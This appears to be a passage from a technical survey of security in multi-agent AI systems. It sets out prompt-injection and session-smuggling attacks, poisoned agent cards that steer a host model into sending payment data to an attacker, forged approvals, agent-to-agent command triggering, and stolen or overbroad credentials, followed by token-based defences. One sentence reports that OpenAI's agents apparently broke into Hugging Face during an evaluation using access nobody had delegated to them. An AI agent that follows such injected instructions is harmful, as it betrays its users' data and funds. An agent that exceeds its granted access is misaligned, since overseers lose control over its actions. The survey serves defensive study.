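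In the second attack, the research assistant sent what looked like further requirements for processing the request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not asked for. This attack assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, which the first attack can reveal. The research assistant had no credential for trading and only had to persuade an agent that did, even though that agent was supposed to be giving it instructions.

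Unit 42 could see the extra turns in these tests because it used an interface built for developers. In most finished products, the user would see only the news summary.

Unit 42 says its research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself. The protocol delivered the messages as designed, and agents often need to ask each other questions mid-task. The weakness is that the client trusted whatever its collaborator sent, which could happen under any protocol that keeps session history. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, and MCP servers less suited to the attack because they generally handle each call separately and do not use a model to compose their replies.

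The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate, tested only one pair of models that Google has since superseded, and had not seen the attack in use. It first recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence. This check would have stopped the share purchase, but probably not the first attack, in which the financial assistant gave away information by answering questions.

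A second recommendation is to compare each incoming message with the user's original request and end the session if the conversation drifts from it. This check, too, should work better against a purchase than against a clarifying question, which may stay on topic.

### How agents advertise themselves

Session smuggling works only if the victim connects to the malicious agent. Under A2A, an agent advertises itself through an agent card, a structured file that gives its name, its skills and the address where it accepts tasks. An orchestrator may read many cards before deciding where to send a task. Whoever writes a card therefore has some influence over that decision, and the card's text may also affect the orchestrator's other actions.

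Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, follows such an attack through a simulated hotel booking:

1. The host agent, which acts as the orchestrator, downloads and stores the cards of the remote agents it knows. One card has instructions hidden in its description field.
2. A user asks for a hotel room and gives a name, destination, dates and payment card details.
3. The host gives its model a single prompt that contains the request, all the stored cards and a list of available tools. One of the tools sends data to any web address.
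4. The model produces a plan whose first step is to send the full booking details to an address named in the poisoned card. Its second step is to delegate the booking as usual.
5. The host carries out both steps.

Each step in the plan is a well-formed call to a tool that the host is allowed to use. The theft is complete before the host delegates anything, so the booking agent could still do its job properly. Since the prompt contains every stored agent card, a poisoned card might in principle affect requests that the host sends to a different agent.

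Keysight's article explains how the attack would work but names no model and gives no success rate. It also promotes the company's product CyPerf, which simulates this attack so that customers can test their defences.

A card can also attract work without containing hidden instructions. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tests this with 106 requests for plane tickets, which GPT-4o and Gemini Pro had to match to one of several agents. The attacker's card copied the genuine one with small changes in wording, such as a name three times as long, a description repeated three times or a more positive tone. Li and colleagues' hostile MCP tools attracted GPT-5 in much the same way, although it never handed over the credentials they were designed to steal. When an agent delegates a task, the call alone may do harm because the task description can contain private information.

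*We Have All the Cards* (2026) argues that orchestrators should treat every agent card as untrusted input, even one from an apparently legitimate provider. It considers attackers who register a new domain and publish a malicious card there, and attackers who break into a legitimate provider's domain and replace its card. Either card can pass A2A's format check because the free-text fields may contain anything.

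A cryptographic signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued the card. It could expose a replaced card if the attacker had not also stolen the provider's signing key, but it would not expose a malicious provider, who can sign a malicious card with a genuine key.

### Claims that someone has already approved

A message can influence cooperating agents by claiming authority, for instance by stating that another agent has already reviewed and approved an action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested forged approvals in a pipeline with four roles. A Supervisor, ordinary software with no model, passed each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieved information, a Validator decided whether to approve the action, and an Executor carried it out on a database built from 1,000 Enron emails. The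 Researcher and Validator used the model Gemma 4 31B.

The team ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each per condition. In the first attack, which the paper calls memory poisoning, the team replaced the Validator with a program that forged an approval every time. In the second, the real Validator stayed in place, but the Researcher retrieved a document that contained a false approval, a confidence score and a claim about where the approval came from. The Validator saw the Researcher's summary without being told its source.

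The team ran both attacks with and without an authorization layer in front of the Executor. This layer allowed an action only if the approval came with a signed token, valid once and only for that task, and a separate policy permitted the action. In some further runs, the team added an Observer, a second call to the same model that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read the summary.

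The paper reports how many unsafe actions went through and how often the attack bypassed the Validator's review. It calls the second measure the judgment bypass rate, *N*_b / *N*_a, where *N*_a is the number of attacked runs with an unsafe task and *N*_b is the number of those runs in which the attack skipped or displaced the Validator's real review.

| Attack | Defence | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Judgment bypass rate |
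|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Validator replaced | Authorization layer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Authorization layer | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Authorization layer and Observer | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The results in the first two rows follow almost entirely from the experiment's design. A program that approves everything bypasses review every time, as the paper acknowledges. The policy copied the labels used for scoring, so enforcing it was bound to stop every unsafe task. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a hand-written policy that had no access to the labels, and again no unsafe task went through. But that policy also agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, and the same group wrote both. The experiment confirms that the Executor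 followed its policy even when the Validator was compromised. It does not address the harder problem of writing a policy that correctly separates safe from unsafe actions in a real organisation.

The team also tested the two checks separately, against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The token alone stopped nothing, because the attacker could sign forged approvals. The policy alone worked as well as both together. Tokens may still stop attackers who lack the key, but the team did not test this.

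The false approval in a document never caused an unsafe action, even with no defence in place. Instead, the Validator treated the claim as suspicious and blocked about half of the safe tasks as a result. It blocked 59.3% of them without the authorization layer and 49.1% with it. The layer cannot have caused this difference, since it acts only after the Validator has approved something, and the difference is within the normal variation between runs.

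Removing the claim reduced the share of safe tasks blocked to 7.4%, which suggests that the claim had caused most of the refusals. Without the claim, the Validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), but the authorization layer stopped all three.

These figures do not show that models can generally detect forged approvals, because the planted claim was conspicuous. Safin and colleagues expect a more plausible one to succeed more often. Dong and colleagues' skill chains usually succeeded with a false approval in a routine progress note, which suggests the same. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable, but a false approval that looks like ordinary paperwork seems much more dangerous than one that emphasizes its authority.

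### What a verified identity settles

Unit 42 recommends that agents present signed cards before they open a session. A signed card lets the other side confirm who issued it and what abilities the agent claims to have. This prevents one agent from posing as another and helps create a reliable record of who sent what. As Unit 42 acknowledges, signed cards don't protect against a trusted agent that an attacker has compromised. Verification would not have changed the outcome of the ServiceNow test, because both agents were genuine.

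An agent's identity can also lead others to trust it, with little regard to the message it sends. Mao and colleagues point out that the software around an orchestrator shows the orchestrator a label for each sub-agent, giving the sub-agent's model and its relation to the orchestrator. Their benchmark can change the label without changing the underlying model, so any change in the sub-agent's influence must come from the label. Verification would stop an agent from displaying a false label, but it would not make a true label good evidence that a particular response is safe.

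*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), an article from the company Pillar Security, describes how an outsider could use one agent to trigger another in Google's public code repository for its Agent Development Kit. The first agent sorted code changes, which anyone on the internet could propose. The second had wider powers and responded only to commands in comments from trusted accounts. But the first agent also posted its comments from a trusted account, so an outsider only had to write a proposal that led it to post the command. The identity check would pass because the comment really did come from a trusted account, and the second agent would start.

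Lisichkin tested the chain in a copy of the set-up, using his own accounts. The model ignored the planted text at first, but followed it once he presented the hand-off as a step that the project's contribution guidelines called for. The second agent's access token let him edit other people's comments and post approving reviews, which was enough to fabricate a record of human approval for a malicious change. The token did not let him add code to the project.

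Google made the repository more secure but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to accept the change. Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable configuration was in production, but the attack took place in the copy.

The check in Google's repository used the identity of the person or agent who posted a comment to decide whether a command was legitimate. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates three permissions that such a check combines: sending messages, approving actions and using tools. It represents communication as a graph of agents and services, where an edge from *u* to *v* means that *u* may send messages to *v*. The edge doesn't give *u* the right to approve anything or use any tool. Approval belongs to a separate set of credential holders, and a policy might require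 signatures from any two out of three of them. In the paper's reimbursement example, an agent may forward a claim that someone has approved the payment without being entitled to sign the approval or trigger the payment.

Under such a scheme, the first agent in Google's repository could have kept its right to post comments. The command would have failed without a maintainer's signature, which the agent could not produce. A false summary from an agent whose identity nobody doubts, for example, could still trick a maintainer into signing.

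## How credentials pass down a chain of agents

In the invoice example, the payment went through because the finance sub-agent held a credential that the payment tool accepted. How an agent gets its credential determines whose name appears in the log and whether authority shrinks or grows between the user and the tool.

### Three ways to give an agent access

An operator can give an agent a shared static key, a fixed secret copied to several programs. The service accepts the key from any of them, and the key contains no information about the user or the task.

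The agent can also use the user's own token, or another token that identifies only the user. This is called impersonation, and a service that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the user. In on-behalf-of delegation, the token identifies both, so the service can see that the agent is acting for the user. The distinction comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It extends OAuth, a widely used framework that lets people give software limited access to their accounts.

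Suppose the user in the invoice example is the finance manager, who is allowed to make payments. The payment service's log would differ as follows.

| Access | What the log shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shared static key | A holder of the finance key made a payment | Which program acted, and for whom |
| User's own token | The finance manager made a payment | That an agent was involved at all |
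| On-behalf-of delegation | The finance sub-agent made a payment for the finance manager | What prompted the payment |

Services often log an agent's calls in the same form as the user's own, as South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. This white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation. Agents that operate a web browser are particularly hard to move to delegation because they use the same pages as the user and bypass the interfaces where a service could ask for a delegated token.

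Delegation and impersonation differ in whom the token identifies. Either kind of token can grant very broad permissions or restrict the agent to certain actions, a short period or a single use.

### Exchanging one token for another

An agent in the middle of a chain receives a token meant for itself and needs a different one for the service it calls next. Under RFC 8693, it gets the new token from an authorization server, which checks tokens and issues them. For the finance sub-agent, the exchange would take six steps:

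1. The orchestrator calls the sub-agent and attaches a token that identifies the user.
2. The sub-agent sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token". It can add an "actor token" that establishes its own identity, and can specify the service it wants to call and the scope it wants.
3. The server validates the tokens and normally authenticates the sub-agent. Without that second check, anyone who stole a token could trade it for others. The subject token may also contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party allowed to act for the user.
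4. The server applies its own policy and decides whether to issue a token, with what scope and with which identities.
5. The server returns the new token. If its scope differs from the one requested, the response must state the scope.
6. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with the new token. The exchange does not cancel the old one.

The actor token is optional, and a request without one can result only in impersonation. Even when the sub-agent supplies one, the server doesn't have to issue a token with both identities.

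Many of these tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed sets of statements called claims. The table shows four such tokens through which the hijacked payment from the invoice example passes. The names and times are invented.

| Call | Subject | Current actor | Nested actors | Audience | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | Finance manager | None | None | Orchestrator | invoices:read | 10:30 |
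| Orchestrator to finance sub-agent | Finance manager | Orchestrator | None | Finance sub-agent | invoices:read | 10:20 |
| Finance sub-agent to payment tool | Finance manager | Finance sub-agent | Orchestrator | Payment tool | **payments:create** | 10:10 |
| Payment tool to payment service | Finance manager | Payment tool | Finance sub-agent, then orchestrator | Payment service | payments:create | 10:05 |

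Inside the third token, the `act` claim for the sub-agent contains another for the orchestrator:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1791367800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

(The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970.)

The scope changes from reading to paying in the third token. An authorization server could issue this token if it checked only that the finance manager is allowed to make payments and that the finance sub-agent's job is to make them.

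RFC 8693 does not require a new token's scope to fit within the old token's scope. It mentions that the new token could be narrower, and suggests limiting scope and lifetime to protect against abuse. In both examples in its appendix, the new token has the same scope as the old one and expires later, by 50 minutes in one example and 59 in the other.

### What the record of the chain is worth

Researchers disagree about whether token exchange records the chain of agent delegation. Prakash (2026) writes in *AIP* that it produces a new token with "no record of the original authorization chain", but Muruaga (2026) writes in *Bounded Agents* that nested actor claims do record the chain.

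RFC 8693 supports Muruaga's account of what a token can contain. It describes nested `act` claims as a "history trail" from the original request to the current actor, with the earliest actor nested most deeply. But the standard also lets the server issue an impersonation token or leave out the earlier actors, and Prakash's description fits either case.

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". In the invoice example, the payment service would see the payment tool acting for the finance manager. It could not refuse the payment on the ground that the request had passed through an orchestrator that reads mail from strangers. An investigator could still use the list of actors afterwards to find out which agents took part.

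An investigator would also have to trust the authorization server that issued the latest token to have listed the earlier agents correctly, because RFC 8693 does not require each agent to sign its own entry.

Three drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth, address these gaps:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six profiles, or sets of rules, for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges. The profiles differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether it is declared or verified.
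- *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) also defines six profiles and sets out when the nested actors become authoritative instead of informational. It names MCP and A2A systems among its intended settings.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one consistent way to represent actors in several kinds of token, along with a way for servers to signal that they support it.

All three are works in progress, not standards. Unless their authors renew them, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* expires on 27 October 2026, McGuinness's draft on 1 November and the draft by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December.

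### Narrowing authority at each hop

Let *C*ᵢ be the set of operations that the agent at hop *i* may perform with the authority passed to it. Authority attenuates along the chain if, at every hop,

*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ.

Each agent then has at most the authority of the agent before it, and the last agent has at most what the user delegated. The condition allows two neighbouring sets to be equal, so an orchestrator may pass on everything it has. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calculates an agent's authority as the intersection of all the sets along the chain. The paper describes each step as strictly reducing authority, but the intersection guarantees only that authority never grows.

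Recording the chain does not enforce this condition, because the actors and the scope are separate claims. Adding the finance sub-agent to the list of actors does not restrict the scope, which the server can leave unchanged or widen. In the table of tokens, the record of the chain is more complete at the third hop, but the authority is also wider.

To enforce attenuation, the authorization server would have to calculate the new scope from the old one. If *Q*ᵢ₊₁ is the set of operations that the next agent's role allows, the server can issue

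*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∩ *Q*ᵢ₊₁.

In the invoice example, *C*ᵢ contains only "read invoices", and the finance sub-agent's role allows both "read invoices" and "make payments". The intersection is "read invoices", so the payment tool would reject the payment. The server in the example mistakenly compared the sub-agent's role with everything the finance manager is allowed to do, instead of with what the manager had delegated for this task.

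Muruaga uses a more detailed version of this calculation. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) lists permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data and prohibited combinations of actions. When authority passes to another agent, the two scopes combine as

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Each step in the chain can shorten the lists of permissions and lengthen the list of prohibitions, but not the reverse. Software outside the model calculates the lists, so the system doesn't rely on agents to do it.

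Muruaga also assigns each resource a number for the damage its misuse could cause, and gives the session a budget for total damage. An agent's "blast radius" is the set of resources within its scope that its remaining budget covers. Muruaga proves that this set never grows from one agent to the next, provided each agent inherits the amount its predecessors have used. If every sub-agent started with a fresh budget, an attacker could get around the limit by having the work passed to another sub-agent. Muruaga tested an implementation in 99 scenarios with chains two to eight hops deep. The theorem covers a single chain, so sub-agents working in parallel would also need a shared count of the budget used.

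Attenuation limits only the authority passed along the chain. The finance sub-agent still has its own payment credential for everyday work, so the payment tool must reject that credential and require a token tied to the current task.

### Restrictions that the holder cannot remove

With token exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server each time it needs a narrower token. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are bearer tokens with attached conditions called caveats. Tallam notes that a caveat can restrict the holder's authority but never expand it.

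This property comes from a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone who has the key can calculate the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. In the invoice example, suppose that the finance system and the payment tool share a secret key *K*:

1. The finance system issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*, which covers everything the finance manager may do, and calculates its code: *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).
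2. The manager's own software adds the caveat *c*₁, "reading only". It uses the old code as the key for the new one: *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁). The orchestrator receives *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but never *s*₀.
3. The orchestrator adds the caveat *c*₂, "October invoices only", and calculates *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). It passes *id*, both caveats and *s*₂ to the finance sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent presents the macaroon and asks for a payment. The payment tool starts from *K*, recalculates each code and finds that *s*₂ is correct. It then checks the request against the caveats and refuses, because *c*₁ allows only reading.

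If the sub-agent deletes *c*₁, the payment tool calculates HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₂), which does not match *s*₂. The sub-agent would need *s*₀ to produce a matching code. It can add a third caveat that reads "payments allowed", but this has no effect because the request must satisfy every caveat.

The read-only restriction holds because the manager's software added it before any agent received the macaroon. If the orchestrator had received the unrestricted version, it could have added the restriction itself, but the format would not have required it to. A hijacked or careless orchestrator could then have passed on the full authority, much as the orchestrator in the original example left out the read-only limit.

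Prakash points out that every service that verifies a macaroon needs the secret key and could therefore forge one. Biscuit avoids this with public-key signatures, which a service can verify without being able to create them. A Biscuit is a series of signed blocks, and each holder can narrow the token's permissions by adding a block. To remove a block, a holder would need an earlier signing key that it never received. Biscuit also has a logic language for writing more complex conditions.

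Adding restrictions offline makes it harder to withdraw access. South writes that when a user revokes an agent's access, there is no clear way to immediately revoke the tokens the agent has already passed on. South considers revocation simpler with token exchange, because a central server issues every token. But under RFC 8693, cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel those derived from it, so an operator has to build that feature. South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential permits, so that an agent could make only one payment, for example, before someone cancels its access.

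### Binding a token to its holder and to one server

Two methods tie a token to a private key that stays with its holder, so a thief who steals only the token can't use it. With mutual TLS, the agent identifies itself with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, and the service checks that the certificate matches the one recorded in the token. With DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), the agent signs a short statement for each request, and the service checks the signature against a key recorded in the token. South notes that FAPI, an OpenID Foundation security profile for high-risk services such as banking, requires one of the two.

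In a chain of agents, each exchange has to keep or renew the binding. *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens* describes how the protection can disappear without warning when an authorization server accepts the agent's key but leaves it out of the token it issues. The next service then has no key to check against. Even a correctly bound token would not have stopped the invoice payment, because the finance sub-agent was the token's rightful holder.

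A token can also be limited to one server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 version of the MCP rules, requires this for connections over the web. When a client requests a token, it must name the server it wants to use in a field called the resource indicator. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The June 2025 version already required the resource indicator (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

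Without these rules, a malicious or compromised server could use tokens received from its clients elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing a client's token to another service. If the payment tool in the example were an MCP server, it would need a separate token for the payment service, as in the fourth row of the table.

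This protection has three limits. First, authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's computer and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from their environment instead. Second, a resource indicator binds a token only if the authorization server supports resource indicators. Third, under the specification, clients send ordinary bearer tokens, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was issued for.

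MCP also has a procedure that works against attenuation. If a client's token does not permit an operation, the server should refuse and state which scope the operation requires. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that combines its earlier scopes with the missing one. If an agent that could only read invoices tried to make a payment, the server would report that this required `payments:create`, and the agent's client would request both scopes. The authorization server would then decide whether to issue the token, involving the user only "if necessary". If it asked the finance manager, the manager could notice that a summary should not require payments. If the server relied on an earlier approval, the payment would go through after a delay.

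### Proposals for agent chains

Several new proposals carry more information along the chain than OAuth does. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which creates a signed record of what a person authorized. The record starts with the person's identity, a description of the task in ordinary language and limits such as permitted tools. Each hand-off adds an entry with the agent's identity, the time and a summary of the action. The signature on each entry covers all the earlier ones, so a service can detect later changes. To check the record, the service needs only the issuer's public key, the current session's identifier and the time.

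HDP records limits but does not enforce them. If the hijacked orchestrator added an entry describing the payment as part of the task, the record would still be valid. Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect such a misleading summary.

Another weakness of version 0.1 is that every signature uses the issuer's key, so a signature does not prove which agent made an entry. If the agents hold that key, any of them can forge entries for the others. If they do not, they must ask the issuer to sign each hand-off, although services can still check the record offline. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

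Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) both keeps a record and enforces limits. For chains of several agents, it uses Biscuit tokens with three kinds of block. The first sets the scope, a spending limit, the maximum number of hand-offs and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates adds a second kind of block, which names the next agent, narrows the scope and states the purpose. A token fails verification if one of these blocks widens the scope. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a third kind of block with the result and its cost.

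Each hand-off adds 340–380 bytes to the token. In a test with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Its implementation rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, including attempts to exceed the permitted number of hand-offs. These results do not show that AIP can stop a hijacked agent from misusing authority it legitimately holds.

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) proposes Delegation Capability Tokens, which build on macaroons. Prakash says the proposal came without a protocol or an implementation. If the tokens use the standard macaroon design, any service that can verify them could also forge them.

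| Proposal | What it adds | What it requires | Limits what agents can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDP | A signed record of the person's authorization and each hand-off | A way to distribute the issuer's public key and a shared session identifier | No |
| AIP | Verifiable agent identities, narrowing at each hand-off and an optional record of the result | Keys for agents and tools that verify the tokens | Yes |
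| Delegation Capability Tokens | Narrowing by the holder without contact with the issuer | A protocol and an implementation | Yes, by design |

Organisations may not need a new format for simpler uses. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools within one organisation while the user is present. They work less well when agents cross organisational boundaries, continue after the user has left or act for several people at once. According to the OpenID Foundation's paper, chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for narrowing scope. A2A defines how agents should authenticate to each other but not how one agent can restrict what the next one does.

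South also warns against creating many incompatible identity systems, because developers would have to build a separate connection for each, and each would have its own weaknesses. The new proposals already show signs of this. HDP and another draft, the Intent Provenance Protocol, use the same signature method to record what a person authorized, but Dalugoda states that the two cannot work together.

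## When credentials are stolen, left over or accepted from the wrong party

Someone can abuse an agent's identity without changing its goal. The agent may do its ordinary work for the wrong person, or an outsider may take its credentials without ever interacting with it. Token exchange and the newer token formats give limited help because they pass on the identity of a user whom some system has already authenticated. If that system accepts the wrong person, every later token in the chain carries the same error.

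### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow's software had this flaw in 2025. Aaron Costello found it after his work on agent discovery. The flaw, called BodySnatcher, let outsiders with no account run AI agents as any user whose email address they knew.

The flaw was in an interface to ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, which follows fixed workflows such as filing a ticket. People can use the chatbot from other services, such as Slack, so the interface has to establish which service is calling and which ServiceNow user is typing. The service identifies itself with a secret that works like a password. ServiceNow can then match the person to an account automatically.

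AppOmni describes two errors in the connections for AI agents that ServiceNow added to this interface. The connections used the same secret in every customer's installation, and they identified users by email address alone, with no second factor such as a code from an authenticator app. Anyone who had the secret could therefore hold a conversation as any user.

This flaw would have been fairly minor if the interface had led only to the old chatbot. An impostor could at most send support staff a message in someone else's name, and the reply went to an address the impostor could not read. But the interface could also start AI agents. ServiceNow's separate entrance for outside agents that use A2A required a login, then converted each request into the chatbot's format and placed it in the chatbot's queue. An attacker could avoid the login by sending a request in that format directly to the chatbot's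 interface.

Costello's demonstration had six steps:

1. The attacker presents the shared secret and an administrator's email address, and the platform links the conversation to the administrator's account.
2. The attacker calls up a record-management agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer and that could create records in any table.
3. The agent prepares to create a new user account and asks for confirmation.
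4. The attacker cannot see the question, but waits a few seconds and sends an approval anyway.
5. The agent creates the account and, after a second blind approval, gives it the administrator role.
6. The attacker resets the new account's password and logs in.

The agent's goal never changed, because it did what its apparent user asked. The case also does not meet the formal condition for a confused deputy, because the platform had authenticated the requester as an administrator, who was allowed to create accounts. An on-behalf-of token would also have named the administrator, alongside the agent, even though someone else made the request.

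The agent was also running in supervised mode, which AppOmni recommends as the first protection against agents that recruit one another. Supervised mode didn't help here because the approval came through the same conversation as the request. Asking for confirmation protects against an impostor only if the system separately checks who is confirming.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow had changed the secret and removed the agent from customers' installations. The vulnerability's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2025-12420, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (MITRE, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 January 2026, two days after the entry appeared. Costello calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but he gives no basis for the ranking. He is more convincing about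 how agents made the flaw worse. The authentication errors were ordinary and would otherwise have let an attacker only send misleading messages, but a powerful agent behind them made it possible to control the whole system.

### Default permissions on Google's platform

BodySnatcher was so serious partly because ServiceNow had given every customer an agent with very broad powers. Google's cloud had a comparable default in the accounts that agents run under. Its Vertex AI Agent Engine hosts agents that customers build, and each one uses a "service agent" when deployed. This is a Google-managed account that software uses to reach other cloud resources, not an AI agent.

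Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, examines what this account could reach. The team deployed an agent with a tool designed to expose credentials. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool queried the cloud's metadata service, an internal address from which programs obtain their credentials, and returned the result. The team then used the credential directly, without going through the agent. It allowed them to:

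- read all the data in the customer project's Cloud Storage, whatever the agent's task
- download packaged software from private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open, and discover other restricted packages there
- read deployment files in the separate project that Google runs for each agent, which named further internal storage that the credential could not open

The credential's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The team did not gain access to those services because Google permits an operation only if both the token's scopes and the account's permissions allow it. The account had permission to read storage but, by default, no permission for Gmail, Calendar or Drive. Unit 42 regards the broad scopes as a latent risk because a later change to the account's permissions could open those services.

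The account gets its permissions from the platform's defaults, and nothing in this arrangement narrows them to what a user has delegated for a particular task. An agent that summarizes one document could hold the same credential as an agent that needs the whole archive.

Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself and ran it in a controlled environment, so the test measures how much an attacker could reach through an agent, not how easily an attacker could gain control of one. Unit 42 suggests that a customer might deploy a harmful agent that someone else has shared as a useful tool. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a separate study from January, found that default configurations in Agent Engine and a second Vertex AI service let users with few privileges take over service-agent roles. So a company's own junior staff could be a threat, as well as outsiders.

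According to Unit 42, Google has since changed the deployment process, so the original test code may no longer work. Google also revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts, and recommends that customers replace the default account with a custom one that has only the permissions the agent needs. It told Unit 42 that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the software images used in production, which rules out one way of attacking many customers at once. Unit 42 doesn't mention any reduction in the default permissions. If they are still as broad, protection depends on each customer setting up a narrower account.

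### The Drift token theft

Unit 42 extracted a credential from a running agent, whereas the attackers in the 2025 Salesloft Drift theft got theirs from the company that supplied the agent. Drift is an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to generate sales leads from conversations with visitors. It connects to these businesses' accounts on other services, especially the customer database Salesforce, and its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for these connections.

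Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as keys to cloud services, which could have let them break into further systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

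The scale of the theft became clear only gradually. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not say they had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's first public warning, on 26 August, concerned Salesforce. Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) updated Google's advisory in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, telling customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services involved. At that point, the attackers' only confirmed use of tokens outside Salesforce was to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

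The AI agent played almost no part. None of these accounts describes anyone giving the chatbot instructions or exploiting its model. The attackers presented the tokens directly to Salesforce, which had no vulnerability of its own, and would have got the same data by stealing the tokens from any other product that held them. Drift mattered because many companies had connected it to their customer records and other systems, so one theft gave access to all of them. The case shows the danger of storing many customers' tokens in one place, but provides no evidence about how agents behave.

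The stolen material included refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. This may explain why a theft by June still gave access in August. Had the tokens been bound to a private key, the attackers could not have used them without stealing the key too. The lack of such a binding also made the theft hard to notice. Krebs on Security cites Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, who points out that attacks with legitimate tokens often go undetected because the attacker stays within the user's existing access.

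In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, using access nobody had delegated to them.

### Agents that nobody uses

Customers could cancel Drift's tokens once they learned of the theft, but a company is less likely to cancel credentials it has forgotten. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used since their creation but still had active access. The term covers chatbots, such as custom GPTs and Microsoft Copilot agents, that staff have connected to company systems or data. The report also found that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions, such as calls to a sales database, relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. These are fixed keys written into the chatbot's configuration, and they have the weaknesses of the shared static keys described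 earlier.

The company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, explains the pattern in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). Business staff often build these chatbots without help from engineers, and many know about passwords and keys but not OAuth. Pasting in a key is the quickest way to get a demo working. The chatbot looks like a helpful assistant, but its access to company systems is configured on a page that the usual access reviews don't cover.

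The person who creates such a chatbot also decides who can use its credentials. In Token Security's example, a sales manager connects a chatbot to Salesforce with an administrator's key and shares the chatbot with the sales team. Everyone on the team can then act through an administrator's account, perhaps without knowing it. Token Security found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation, and that 41% of those connected to external tools could both read and change data.

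BodySnatcher shows how an attacker can exploit an agent that nobody uses. The record-management agent only had to have the status "active"; it didn't have to be available in any chat channel. Customers who had never used it were as exposed as those who used it daily. AppOmni therefore advises ServiceNow's customers to review agents that have been idle for more than 90 days and switch off those they don't need.

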